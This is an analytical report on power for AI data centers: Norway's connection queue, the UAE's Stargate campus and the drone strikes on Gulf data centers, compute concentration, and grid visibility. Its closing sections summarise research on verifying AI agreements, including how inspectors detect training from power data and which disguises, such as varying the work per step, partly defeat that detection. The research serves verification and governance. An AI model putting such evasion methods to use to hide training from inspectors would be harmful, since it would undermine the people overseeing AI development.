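The main business federation, NHO, agrees that the queue is a problem but objects to a licensing scheme as the remedy. Its director of industrial policy argues that licensing would take years, while readiness tests and a queuing fee could clear the queue in months (Strandskog (2026), in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå*). The screening in Texas, which removed most of the capacity requested from Oncor, offers some support for this. But screening removes only projects that nobody was going to build. If the remaining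 projects still need more power than the region has, someone has to choose between them.

A week before the announcement, the Progress Party, the largest opposition party, asked for faster handling of all the data center proposals in parliament, according to Digi.no's *Frp ber regjeringen om hurtig behandling av datasentre* (2026). The list from the governing Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet), *Norge trenger datasentre*, would give priority to critical public needs and make large customers pay more of the costs they impose on the grid. It also suggests that data centers could help pay for new generation and that the state could own part of especially useful projects. It includes no new tax on data centers.

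Upcoming technical rules would also require data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips and to limit how quickly their demand rises or falls. Nscale accepts the need for the rules, but told Statnett that suppliers of backup power and control equipment may not be ready in time.

Norway has required data center operators to register with the state since 2025, but it still has trouble measuring how much electricity they use. NVE found that some data centers' meters carried another industry's code, so their consumption can be counted in that industry's statistics. The government would need better figures to ration power between industries.

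### Which European rules apply

Norway is not in the European Union, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A new EU law applies in Norway only after the EU and these three countries agree to add it to the EEA agreement and Norway puts it into effect.

Norway adopted the EU's data protection regulation through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement in 2018, so a German company can process personal data in Narvik on the same terms as at home. EEA state aid rules also limit how far Norway can subsidize a campus through cheap public loans or power.

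Energy law is less uniform. The government's bill on waste heat, published on Regjeringen.no, used the same size thresholds as the EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive, though Norway had not decided whether to adopt the directive. Norway has adopted earlier EU rules that require fair access to the grid, so a license that favors some data centers over others will probably need objective criteria. Denmark is bound by the same principle and has written a definition of a socially useful data center into law, which suggests that such criteria are possible.

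### What the power is for

Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, presented the Narvik project as the next step in a Norwegian tradition of turning hydropower into exports such as aluminum and fertilizer. Data centers can easily outbid those industries for power. Rent of $11.6 million a year per megawatt works out to about $1,300 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A smelter needs around 14 MWh to make a ton of aluminum worth roughly $3,000, so it brings in a little over $200 per MWh. But much of the rent pays for imported chips, so Norway keeps far less than $1,300 per MWh.

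The local benefits depend heavily on ownership. In July, Nscale set up a company with Nordkraft, a power group based in Narvik, to run the campus (Nscale, 2026). Nordkraft owns 49 percent of the company, which is hiring locally and plans to buy services such as catering and snow removal from businesses in the region. Local municipalities own most of Nordkraft, so they should get some of the profit. Nordkraft also owns the regional grid, so it has a stake in one of the grid's largest customers.

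At a constant 230 MW, Kvandal would consume 2.0 TWh a year, while Nordkraft's own plants in the region produce less than 1.3 TWh. Northern prices are low because the region can't export all of its surplus power, and every large new customer uses up some of that surplus. As it shrinks, northern prices should rise toward those in the south, and households and smelters in the zone will pay more. Hydropower owners will gain, and since many of them are public bodies, residents may get some of the money back through their municipalities, though not necessarily in proportion to their bills.

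Electrification projects compete for the same power. For example, Equinor plans to replace the gas turbines at its Hammerfest gas plant, also in the far north, with electricity from the grid. More wind farms and transmission lines would ease the competition, but they are often built on land where Sami herders graze reindeer. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licenses for two wind farms at Fosen, in central Norway, were invalid because they violated the herders' rights. New generation in the north could easily take longer to build than the data centers that would use it.

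The government plans to give priority to "socially useful" data centers, but when ministers announced the policy they did not yet know which ones would qualify, according to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). Kvandal would be hard to classify. Labour wants data centers that contribute to Norway's digital security, emergency preparedness and AI development, but the campus has a London-based owner and an American tenant, which says it needs the capacity for customers across Europe. The OpenAI plan included a promise of priority for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, which Microsoft's announcement did not repeat.

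## The United Arab Emirates: a planned 5-gigawatt campus and a war

Norway has cheap power but has stopped reserving it for new data centers, whereas the UAE is building power plants partly to supply them. The UAE's government is also involved with the land, the grid and the developer. In May 2025, these advantages made Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, look like the best place outside the United States for a very large AI campus. Less than ten months later, drones hit two data centers in the country.

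### One buyer for the power

In Abu Dhabi, a single state company, Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), buys the output of the large power plants. It decides what the emirate needs, invites bids and signs power purchase agreements that last for decades. The state usually keeps a majority stake in each plant, and foreign investors take the rest. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), in a chapter by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that this arrangement reduces lenders' risk and so keeps prices low.

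Accepting a lower return over a longer period can greatly reduce the price an owner needs to charge for power. Masdar, a state-backed renewable energy company, is building a solar and battery project for EWEC that will cost about $6 billion and should supply 1 GW around the clock. An owner who wanted a 10 percent return over 15 years, the terms used earlier for on-site gas plants, would need about $90 per MWh to cover the capital cost. An owner who accepted 5 percent over 25 years would need $49.

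In MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025), Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, says this use of state-owned plants and state contracts will be difficult to copy in other markets. She counts it as one reason the UAE is ahead of Saudi Arabia.

In return, a data center company gives up some choice in how it gets power. According to Chambers, Gulf countries generally don't allow corporate or virtual PPAs, and most prohibit "wheeling", in which a generator sends power to a particular customer over the public grid. So Microsoft could not make a deal there like the one it has with the owner of Three Mile Island. It can buy from the grid or generate its own power behind the meter. Abu Dhabi offers a "self-supply" license for the second option.

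### Where the campus will get its electricity

The campus is planned to run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The plants announced so far are in front of the meter. They will sell their power to the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, and the campus will presumably buy its power from the grid.

The closest thing to a dedicated plant is Al Dhafra, a 1 GW gas plant that belongs to the state-controlled utility TAQA. Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025) reports that it "will provide power to data centre projects". But TAQA will sell the output to EWEC under a 24-year contract, and TAQA's transmission business will build the lines connecting the new supply to the new demand.

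| Source | Size | Cost | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Dhafra, simple gas turbines | 1 GW | $0.98 billion | 2027 |
| Round-the-clock solar project | 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, for a constant 1 GW | About $6 billion | 2027 |
| Taweelah C, gas | 2.6 GW | $2.1 billion | 2029 |
| More reactors at the Barakah nuclear plant | Not settled | Not settled | No date |

The energy newsletter MEES gives 2027 as the date for the first two plants, so the first 200 MW of the campus will have to start on power the grid already has. Having that power available is an advantage over most American sites. For this first stage, the campus will need 240 MW at a PUE of 1.2, or a little over 1 percent of the country's electricity use.

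The first full gigawatt would be harder to supply, because it would draw about 1,200 MW and the two plants due in 2027 can't be counted on for 2 GW between them. To supply 1 GW for 24 hours, the solar project has to collect at least 24 GWh, plus whatever the batteries lose. Its 5.2 GW of panels would need 4.6 hours at full output to collect the 24 GWh, and haze or dust could leave it short. An industry source told MEED that the Al Dhafra gas plant is designed as the solar project's backup (*Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants*, 2024).

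The full campus would change the whole country's power system. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts its possible consumption at a quarter of current national demand, which simple arithmetic supports:

5,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 43.8 TWh, against national demand of 173 TWh

If the 5 GW refers to IT capacity, cooling would push the share to about 30 percent. Taweelah C will cover at most part of this, because it also has to supply other customers, and Abu Dhabi expects its own demand to double by 2050 (Rahman, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*). New reactors won't arrive soon either. MEED reported in April 2025 that the government might delay ordering them by a year or two. For now, nuclear power for the campus means a share of the output from reactors that already supply other customers, much as it did for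 Amazon at Susquehanna.

Some forecasters don't expect the campus to grow that quickly. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, cited by Chambers, estimated in March 2026 that the UAE's data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025 and will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. A one-gigawatt load running constantly would use 8.8 TWh a year, so Wood Mackenzie's main forecast seems too low to include even the campus's first gigawatt at full load for a whole year. The firm also has scenarios with faster growth, which would require more gas turbines.

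It isn't clear who will pay for the grid work. Energy Connects' *TAQA and EWEC drive UAE’s AI strategy and net zero goals* describes an investment of 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion) that includes Al Dhafra and the solar project. A quarter of it, about $2.5 billion, is for the grid and will join TAQA's regulated asset base, the investment on which it earns a guaranteed return. In the US, this would start an argument about whether households were paying for data centers, but Abu Dhabi's government can settle the question itself by charging the campus more or absorbing the cost.

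### From the announcement to the first buildings

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The plan was for 5 GW on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) of desert, though later reports give the area as 19.2 square kilometers.

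The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will reportedly cost $30 billion. Khazna, a data center company owned by G42, is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the developer has very close ties to the people who decide on land and power.

In October 2025 a G42 official told Reuters that the company was "in deep discussions" with American cloud companies about the other 4 GW (Maccioni, 2025). US approval for the chips was still uncertain, and the first license came a month later.

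The first phase has slipped slightly. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, promised in December 2025 that 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 workers were then on the site, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, TradeArabia reports in *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

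On December 8, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings were complete. But Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* explains that the site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before the owner puts the computers to work. At the price Microsoft pays Nebius, 200 MW rents for $2.3 billion a year, so each quarter of delay costs about $580 million if the chips are ready.

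Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which is probably too early. The estimate is still based on the November 2025 satellite image, which showed only two buildings. Epoch's optimistic case assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings start together in December 2025 and take 18 months each, while its median allows for staggered starts. But in December 2026, Khazna was only beginning to mobilize for the next phase.

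If Khazna starts the other eight buildings in January 2027 and matches the 18 months that the first two took, it will finish in the middle of 2028. Staggered starts would push completion toward the end of 2028. G42 predicted in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, which gives about the same date.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces.

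In its first notice, on March 1, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centers, "creating sparks and fire", and that the fire department had cut the power (quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). A day later, it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, 2026).

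Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers, so that a customer who keeps copies in two zones can survive a fire or power cut in one. The UAE region has three zones, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes took out two at once, so standard backup plans failed. Fire and water heavily damaged buildings and equipment.

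Customers who could move to another region recovered fairly quickly. The ride-hailing service Careem and the delivery service Talabat both had trouble but were soon working again, according to the business news site EnterpriseAM, which restored its own website by moving it to another Amazon region. In the same report, Amazon "strongly recommends" that its Middle Eastern customers move to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

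The data centers took much longer to recover. On April 30, Amazon confirmed that neither its UAE nor its Bahrain region could support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put full recovery at nearly half a year, but Amazon's website still listed disruptions on September 11, more than six months after the strikes.

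In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site's location had not been public. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran had already attacked.

### A new plan for the other four gigawatts

The UAE revised its plan after the Iranian attacks, according to six unnamed people cited in a Reuters report (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt should continue near the air base, with some added protection. The other 4 GW will probably go to a network of sites around the country.

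Officials are considering putting some of these data centers underground and housing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They are also adding air defenses to the design, including interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their electronics. The design is also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and schedules.

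G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Both accounts can be true, since Khazna finished the first two buildings within the year, though not within the promised quarter, and nobody has reported that construction of the other 4 GW had begun. Changing the layout at this stage would mostly take extra design time.

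### What spreading out does to cost, power and speed

Spreading the computers out limits what one attack can destroy, and should help an AI campus more than it helped Amazon. Many of Amazon's customers needed at least two of three zones working, so losing two stopped their services. If two of ten equal sites go down, a company that rents computing capacity by the megawatt loses a fifth of that capacity and can send users' requests to the other eight sites or to another country.

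The benefit is smaller for the largest training runs, which need many chips working together. Separate sites would need very large data links between them, and those links are also exposed.

Dispersing data centers makes them harder to defend against air attack. One battery of interceptors can protect several buildings on a single campus, whereas twenty sites of 200 MW would need many more batteries or would have to share them. The UAE may be able to rely on defenses it already has around cities and bases, but putting data centers near bases would also put them near military targets.

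Putting a data center underground protects the computers better than the power and cooling equipment they depend on. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 200 MW site inside a mountain has to get rid of about 200 MW of heat, and at least some of the cooling equipment has to be outside. The site also depends on transformers and lines above ground, so an attacker who can't reach the chips can still shut them down by hitting a substation.

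Separate sites also complicate the power supply. The state could have served a single campus with a few very large lines and substations, but each separate site needs its own substation and, for reliability, at least two lines. The mountains are mainly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, far from the plants that EWEC is building in Abu Dhabi. A different utility serves the northern emirates, and its planned 2.6 GW gas plant in Ajman was still out to tender in December 2026, according to MEED's *Clarifications begin for 2.6GW Ajman power plant* (2026). Until that plant opens, a large northern site would probably need power from Abu Dhabi and new lines to carry it.

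One advantage of smaller sites is that a grid can often supply 200 MW where it couldn't supply 4 GW. Khazna also has some experience with them. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that the company's 100 MW data center in Ajman was nearly ready to hand over in December, though Epoch AI notes that it was more than a year late. Labor would limit how many sites Khazna could build at once. The first 200 MW had 5,000 workers, so twenty such sites would need about 100,000.

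The extra cost is unlikely to stop the project by itself. Epoch's general estimate is $44 billion per GW, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If dispersal and protection added 20 percent to the other $14 billion, the increase would be $2.8 billion per GW, or about three months' rent. A year's delay would cost at least as much.

### Whether the Gulf is still worth the risk

Some analysts think the war has destroyed the main reason to build in the Gulf. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

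Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published by a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that Gulf data centers will remain in danger after the fighting ends. To get American chips, G42 had to give up Chinese technology and side with Washington. The US military used AI that runs on Amazon's cloud to help identify targets in Iran. Iran then treated the region's data centers as part of the American war effort and published a list of 29 technology targets, including G42. A ceasefire does not change any of this. If the argument is right, the conditions that make a Gulf site acceptable to Washington also make it a target for Iran.

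Others think companies can manage the risk. Combs's *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Investment has continued. Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026) reports that the $2.1 billion plant got its financing in November, months after the attacks. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) describes a framework agreement for another AI campus.

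This evidence is fairly weak. Taweelah C has a state company as its buyer, so its lenders are mostly relying on the government of Abu Dhabi. A framework agreement doesn't commit anyone to much. The completion of the first 200 MW is better evidence, but most of the decisions behind it came before the war.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much danger a tenant should accept. Suppose an attack destroys one 100 MW building at Stargate UAE, a tenth of Epoch's $37.9 billion, and stops the whole gigawatt for six months:

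$3.8 billion + $5.8 billion of lost rent = $9.6 billion

If the chance of such an attack is 6 percent a year, the expected loss over five years is $2.9 billion, the same as the cost of a year's delay at home for a company that can put off buying its chips. A company with its chips already in storage could accept a 24 percent yearly chance. On these assumptions, building in the UAE can still make sense for a company that faces a long wait elsewhere, but not for one that could get power in Texas or Finland at about the same time. The UAE's cheap electricity hardly matters, because a 3 percent yearly chance of attack would cancel out the $263 million a year it saves.

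G42 probably owns the chips, so if an attack destroyed them, G42 and its backers would lose the equipment, while OpenAI would lose the use of it. That may be why American tenants seem calmer than the attacks would suggest. OpenAI's willingness to stay is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the site is.

The price of insurance would be a better guide. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner needs separate cover or a government guarantee. A yearly premium of 1 percent on $37.9 billion would be $379 million, or 12 days' rent, which the project could easily afford. A 10 percent premium would take a third of the year's rent. Insurers may also refuse to cover so much in one place at any price, which is another reason to build smaller sites. If only the UAE government will insure the campus, the state will be bearing a risk that still exists.

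The contracts that American cloud companies sign could settle much of the argument. If one of them puts its own chips in a site that Khazna starts after the war, it will have judged the danger tolerable with its own money at stake. If the remaining 4 GW goes ahead only with G42's chips and state guarantees, or doesn't go ahead, the pessimists are probably right. Whether Amazon restores its damaged zones in the same places would also be useful evidence, and a new satellite image could show whether work on the next eight buildings has actually begun.

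## Who gets the capacity and what governments can see

On-site power plants and foreign campuses can both bring computing capacity online sooner, but few companies can afford to build either. They can also leave the public knowing less about a data center, because the utility that would normally measure its demand may not be involved.

### Who can afford to skip the queue

In principle, a small data center could do what Meta and Microsoft are doing. Gas engines come in units of a few megawatts and fuel cells in units of 0.3 MW, so a 10 MW plant shouldn't cost much more per megawatt than a 1,000 MW one. But small companies usually lack credit. Equipment makers want deposits long before the plant runs, and lenders want a creditworthy tenant with a long contract.

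A neocloud that does get a loan pays more for it, probably at least 8.5 percent without a guarantor, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part of the debt for Anthropic's chips. A 1 GW site with its own $5 billion plant costs about $43 billion. If the owner borrowed all of it, the difference in interest would be:

$43 billion × (8.5% − 5.75%) = $1.2 billion a year

That is a tenth of the site's rent. The power plant accounts for only $138 million of it, so on-site power adds fairly little to the advantage large companies already have when they buy chips.

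Large companies also get priority with the builders of on-site plants. Latitude Media reports that few builders can deliver a plant at gigawatt scale. Thomas found that AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had leased over 10 GW of on-site power, about two and a half times all the on-site power running in October 2026.

Ownership of AI chips was already becoming more concentrated. The five largest owners' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Very little on-site power was running by the end of 2025, so it can't have caused much of this increase in concentration.

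Chip owners often rent their chips to someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| AI lab | Capacity used, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
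| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million of the roughly 20 million in the world, or 31 percent. The rest of the capacity was used for other things, including work for ordinary cloud customers.

Epoch AI thinks the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's capacity within a few years. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. If both rates continued through 2027, OpenAI's share would rise from 9 to 21 percent. The company would need a great deal of money and power to sustain that growth, but on-site plants can supply the power.

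### Whether more supply helps everyone else

Developers can reply that new capacity helps smaller customers too. If a neocloud opens a site two years early, more chips are available to rent, and rents should be lower than otherwise. This argument holds if the supply of power limits AI computing. If the supply of chips is the limit, the early site only gets chips that another company would have used, and the total supply stays the same.

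So far the largest customers have taken much of the new capacity. The neoclouds Nebius and Nscale have each signed multi-billion-dollar contracts with Microsoft. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. All seven US Stargate sites are to serve OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, and at their planned 9 GW they would have as much computing capacity as the world had at the end of 2025.

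Smaller companies may still benefit indirectly. A lab that moves into a new site may give up older chips elsewhere, and a start-up that pays to use a finished model doesn't need chips of its own. Extra supply therefore probably helps people who use AI models more than people who want to train them. The best test would be to compare what small customers pay over time for an hour on the same chip with what Microsoft pays under its long contracts.

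Universities work on a much smaller scale. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academics about the chips available to them and measured what such chips could do. They found that four chips could train a small language model in 18 days, while its developers had used 64 chips for three days. A lot of useful research needs no more than that. But a few chips aren't enough to study how the largest models behave during training, and a gigawatt campus in Texas will help academics do that only if someone reserves part of it for them.

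Many countries have no large sites. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only a little over 30 countries hosted cloud data centers with AI chips. Companies in other countries can rent capacity abroad, but they depend on a foreign owner's prices and a foreign government's rules.

### What the companies promised their hosts

The Norwegian promise was weak from the start. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote that Aker and Nscale "will also work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. The announcement did not specify a share of the capacity, a price or a way to apply.

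Microsoft's contracts leave little capacity for priority customers. At the usual rent, the first contract alone pays for more capacity than the campus's first two buildings will have, and the second adds more chips in 2027. Nscale could still set aside part of a later phase for priority customers. Norwegian start-ups can also rent capacity in Microsoft's cloud, but that option is open to start-ups in other countries too, such as Spain.

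The UAE has more than a promise of capacity, because G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, but Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the campus's user. No public document seems to reserve a share of the capacity for Emirati agencies or companies. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would make ChatGPT available throughout the country, which gives people a useful service but no control over the computers.

A host that has only a tenant's promise of access to the chips depends on the next tenant to make the same promise, which did not happen in Norway. A host that owns the chips can use them itself when the tenant's contract ends.

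### What a grid connection reveals

A utility has a large customer's capacity request and the engineering studies, and it meters the customer's consumption. The grid operator also needs to know how the site behaves during a fault, because a sudden drop of several hundred megawatts can disturb a whole region.

In spring 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids, issued a "Level 3" alert, its most serious kind, about computing loads. The alert (NERC, 2026) covers modeling, studies, fault recorders and commissioning. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), grid companies should collect each site's modeling data and settings and study the stability of affected areas at least once a year.

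NERC also wants to regulate the data centers directly. Under its draft criteria, it would register sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. According to Steptoe's *NERC releases proposed registration requirements for computational load customers*, a working group urged NERC to require registered sites to coordinate with grid operators in real time and follow their instructions. NERC has since sent FERC a reliability standard with higher thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

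All of these tests depend on a connection to the grid, so they do not cover off-grid sites, whatever their size. Other agencies and companies still learn something about these sites.

| Source of information | Grid-connected site | Off-grid site |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and grid operator | Requested capacity, metered demand, behavior in faults | Nothing |
| Air permit | Number and size of backup generators | Make, number and size of the main generators |
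| Gas contracts and pipeline filings | Usually nothing | Maximum daily gas supply |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, substation | The same, with a power plant and perhaps no substation |
| Heat | Roughly equal to the electricity used | About two and a half times the electricity used |

The last row follows from the efficiency of the generators. Engines that turn 40 percent of their fuel into electricity burn 3,000 MW of gas to supply 1,200 MW. They give off the other 1,800 MW as heat, and the data center turns its 1,200 MW into heat as well. A data center with an off-grid gas plant is therefore easier to find from the air than one on the grid, even though it does not appear in the utility's records.

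### What stays private

Even when a regulator has a record of a project, the public may not learn of it in time. According to Thomas, Ohio's HB 15 created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no requirement for public notice, a hearing or consultation with local officials. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements while negotiating with them over land and tax breaks, so residents may learn of a project only when the terms are nearly settled.

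Tenants are the hardest to identify. The partners in Vistra's project near Midland have not named the AI lab that will use it, and Epoch often doesn't know who is renting a site or how much of it they use. A building's owner may also know little about what the tenant runs there.

The US has no public register of data centers and their electricity use, so even the government's own analysts rely on market research firms. Berkeley Lab's 2026 estimate, by Smith and colleagues, uses data from Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. SemiAnalysis tracks data centers with satellite images but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An investor may therefore know more about the industry than a state regulator.

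### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI publishes most of its findings for free. According to its *Methodology*, it finds sites through news reports, company statements or older satellite images. Its researchers look for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. They then check permits and buy detailed images, and sometimes use thermal drone images to see whether the site is running.

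Cooling equipment is the main clue to capacity, because a site with more or larger cooling units can run more computers. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gives the capacity of one unit from its type, its size and its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT capacity = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch then multiplies IT capacity by 1.2 for large cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get the site's total power draw. If it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from the chips the owner was buying at the time.

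At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Few estimates are that close, and Epoch thinks 80 percent of its IT capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 1,000 MW probably has between 710 and 1,400 MW. Estimates based on specifications for the same cooling equipment can be off by up to a factor of two.

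Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for the building. It now compares independent sources where it can. For Abilene, six sources gave 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

The sites Epoch has found account for about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings may also be hard to identify because they have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

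Foreign sites are often harder to measure because fewer permits are available online. In November 2026, Epoch's latest detailed image of Stargate UAE was a year old, and Epoch did not know what kind of cooling the campus would use.

### Power as a check on an AI agreement

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Each government would need a way to check that the others had no secret sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal to monitor power grids and off-grid generation, because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW.

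*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a site could be before such methods failed. The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite can see | What else uses that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on a small building | 335–1,325 known data centers worldwide, plus factories and crypto mines |
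| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Thousands more data centers, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a shipping container | Millions of ordinary businesses |

They conclude sites above 10 MW are mostly visible. One program that searches satellite images found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, though, and intelligence agencies may do better.

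More computing will also fit unseen below the 10 MW line each year. With the chips that Epoch expects at the full Stargate UAE, 10 MW would support about 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a search of utility records won't find a site with its own generators, whatever its size, and that such a site will look less suspicious if on-site power becomes normal. But a 130 MW gas plant still needs a large fuel supply and gives off a lot of heat. A country determined to hide a site that size could instead use a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, some of which produce that much electricity.

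Governments can photograph a data center abroad by satellite without the host country's permission, but they need its cooperation to get utility records or inspect the site. If the host has signed the agreement, inspectors could visit a site in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Texas. Otherwise, other governments have to rely on images, informants and records of where the chips went.

Those chip records may be the better check. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think there are around a million that nobody could trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several methods, including satellite images, inspections and information from data center equipment suppliers, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

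### What a power meter can tell about the work inside

Once inspectors know about a site, they may want to find out whether it is training a model or serving users. During training, power use rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together and less while they exchange results.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that searches a facility's total power demand for this rhythm and tracks the rhythm as it drifts. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other cases.

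They then tried eight ways to hide the training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. At its strongest, this hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, the model also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to learn as much. If the same increase applies to large models, a 100-day run on a 1 GW site would cost an extra $3.0–8.5 billion in rent.

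Ordinary utility meters are too slow for this method, which needs at least two readings a second. Many record consumption only every 15 minutes or every hour. An inspector could clamp a fast enough meter to the power cables, whether they come from the grid or an off-grid plant.

Batteries are a bigger problem. Kimpson and colleagues mostly assume that nothing between the chips and the meter changes the signal, but batteries like xAI's in Memphis are there to absorb these swings. Grid operators also want smoother demand, so a company has an innocent reason to remove the pattern the inspector needs. The meter would have to go between the batteries and the computers, inside the company's building.

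Measuring power closer to the chip gives more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Four ways of disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent. However, the study covered only one chip, and inspectors would need lasting access to the hardware to use the method at a large site.

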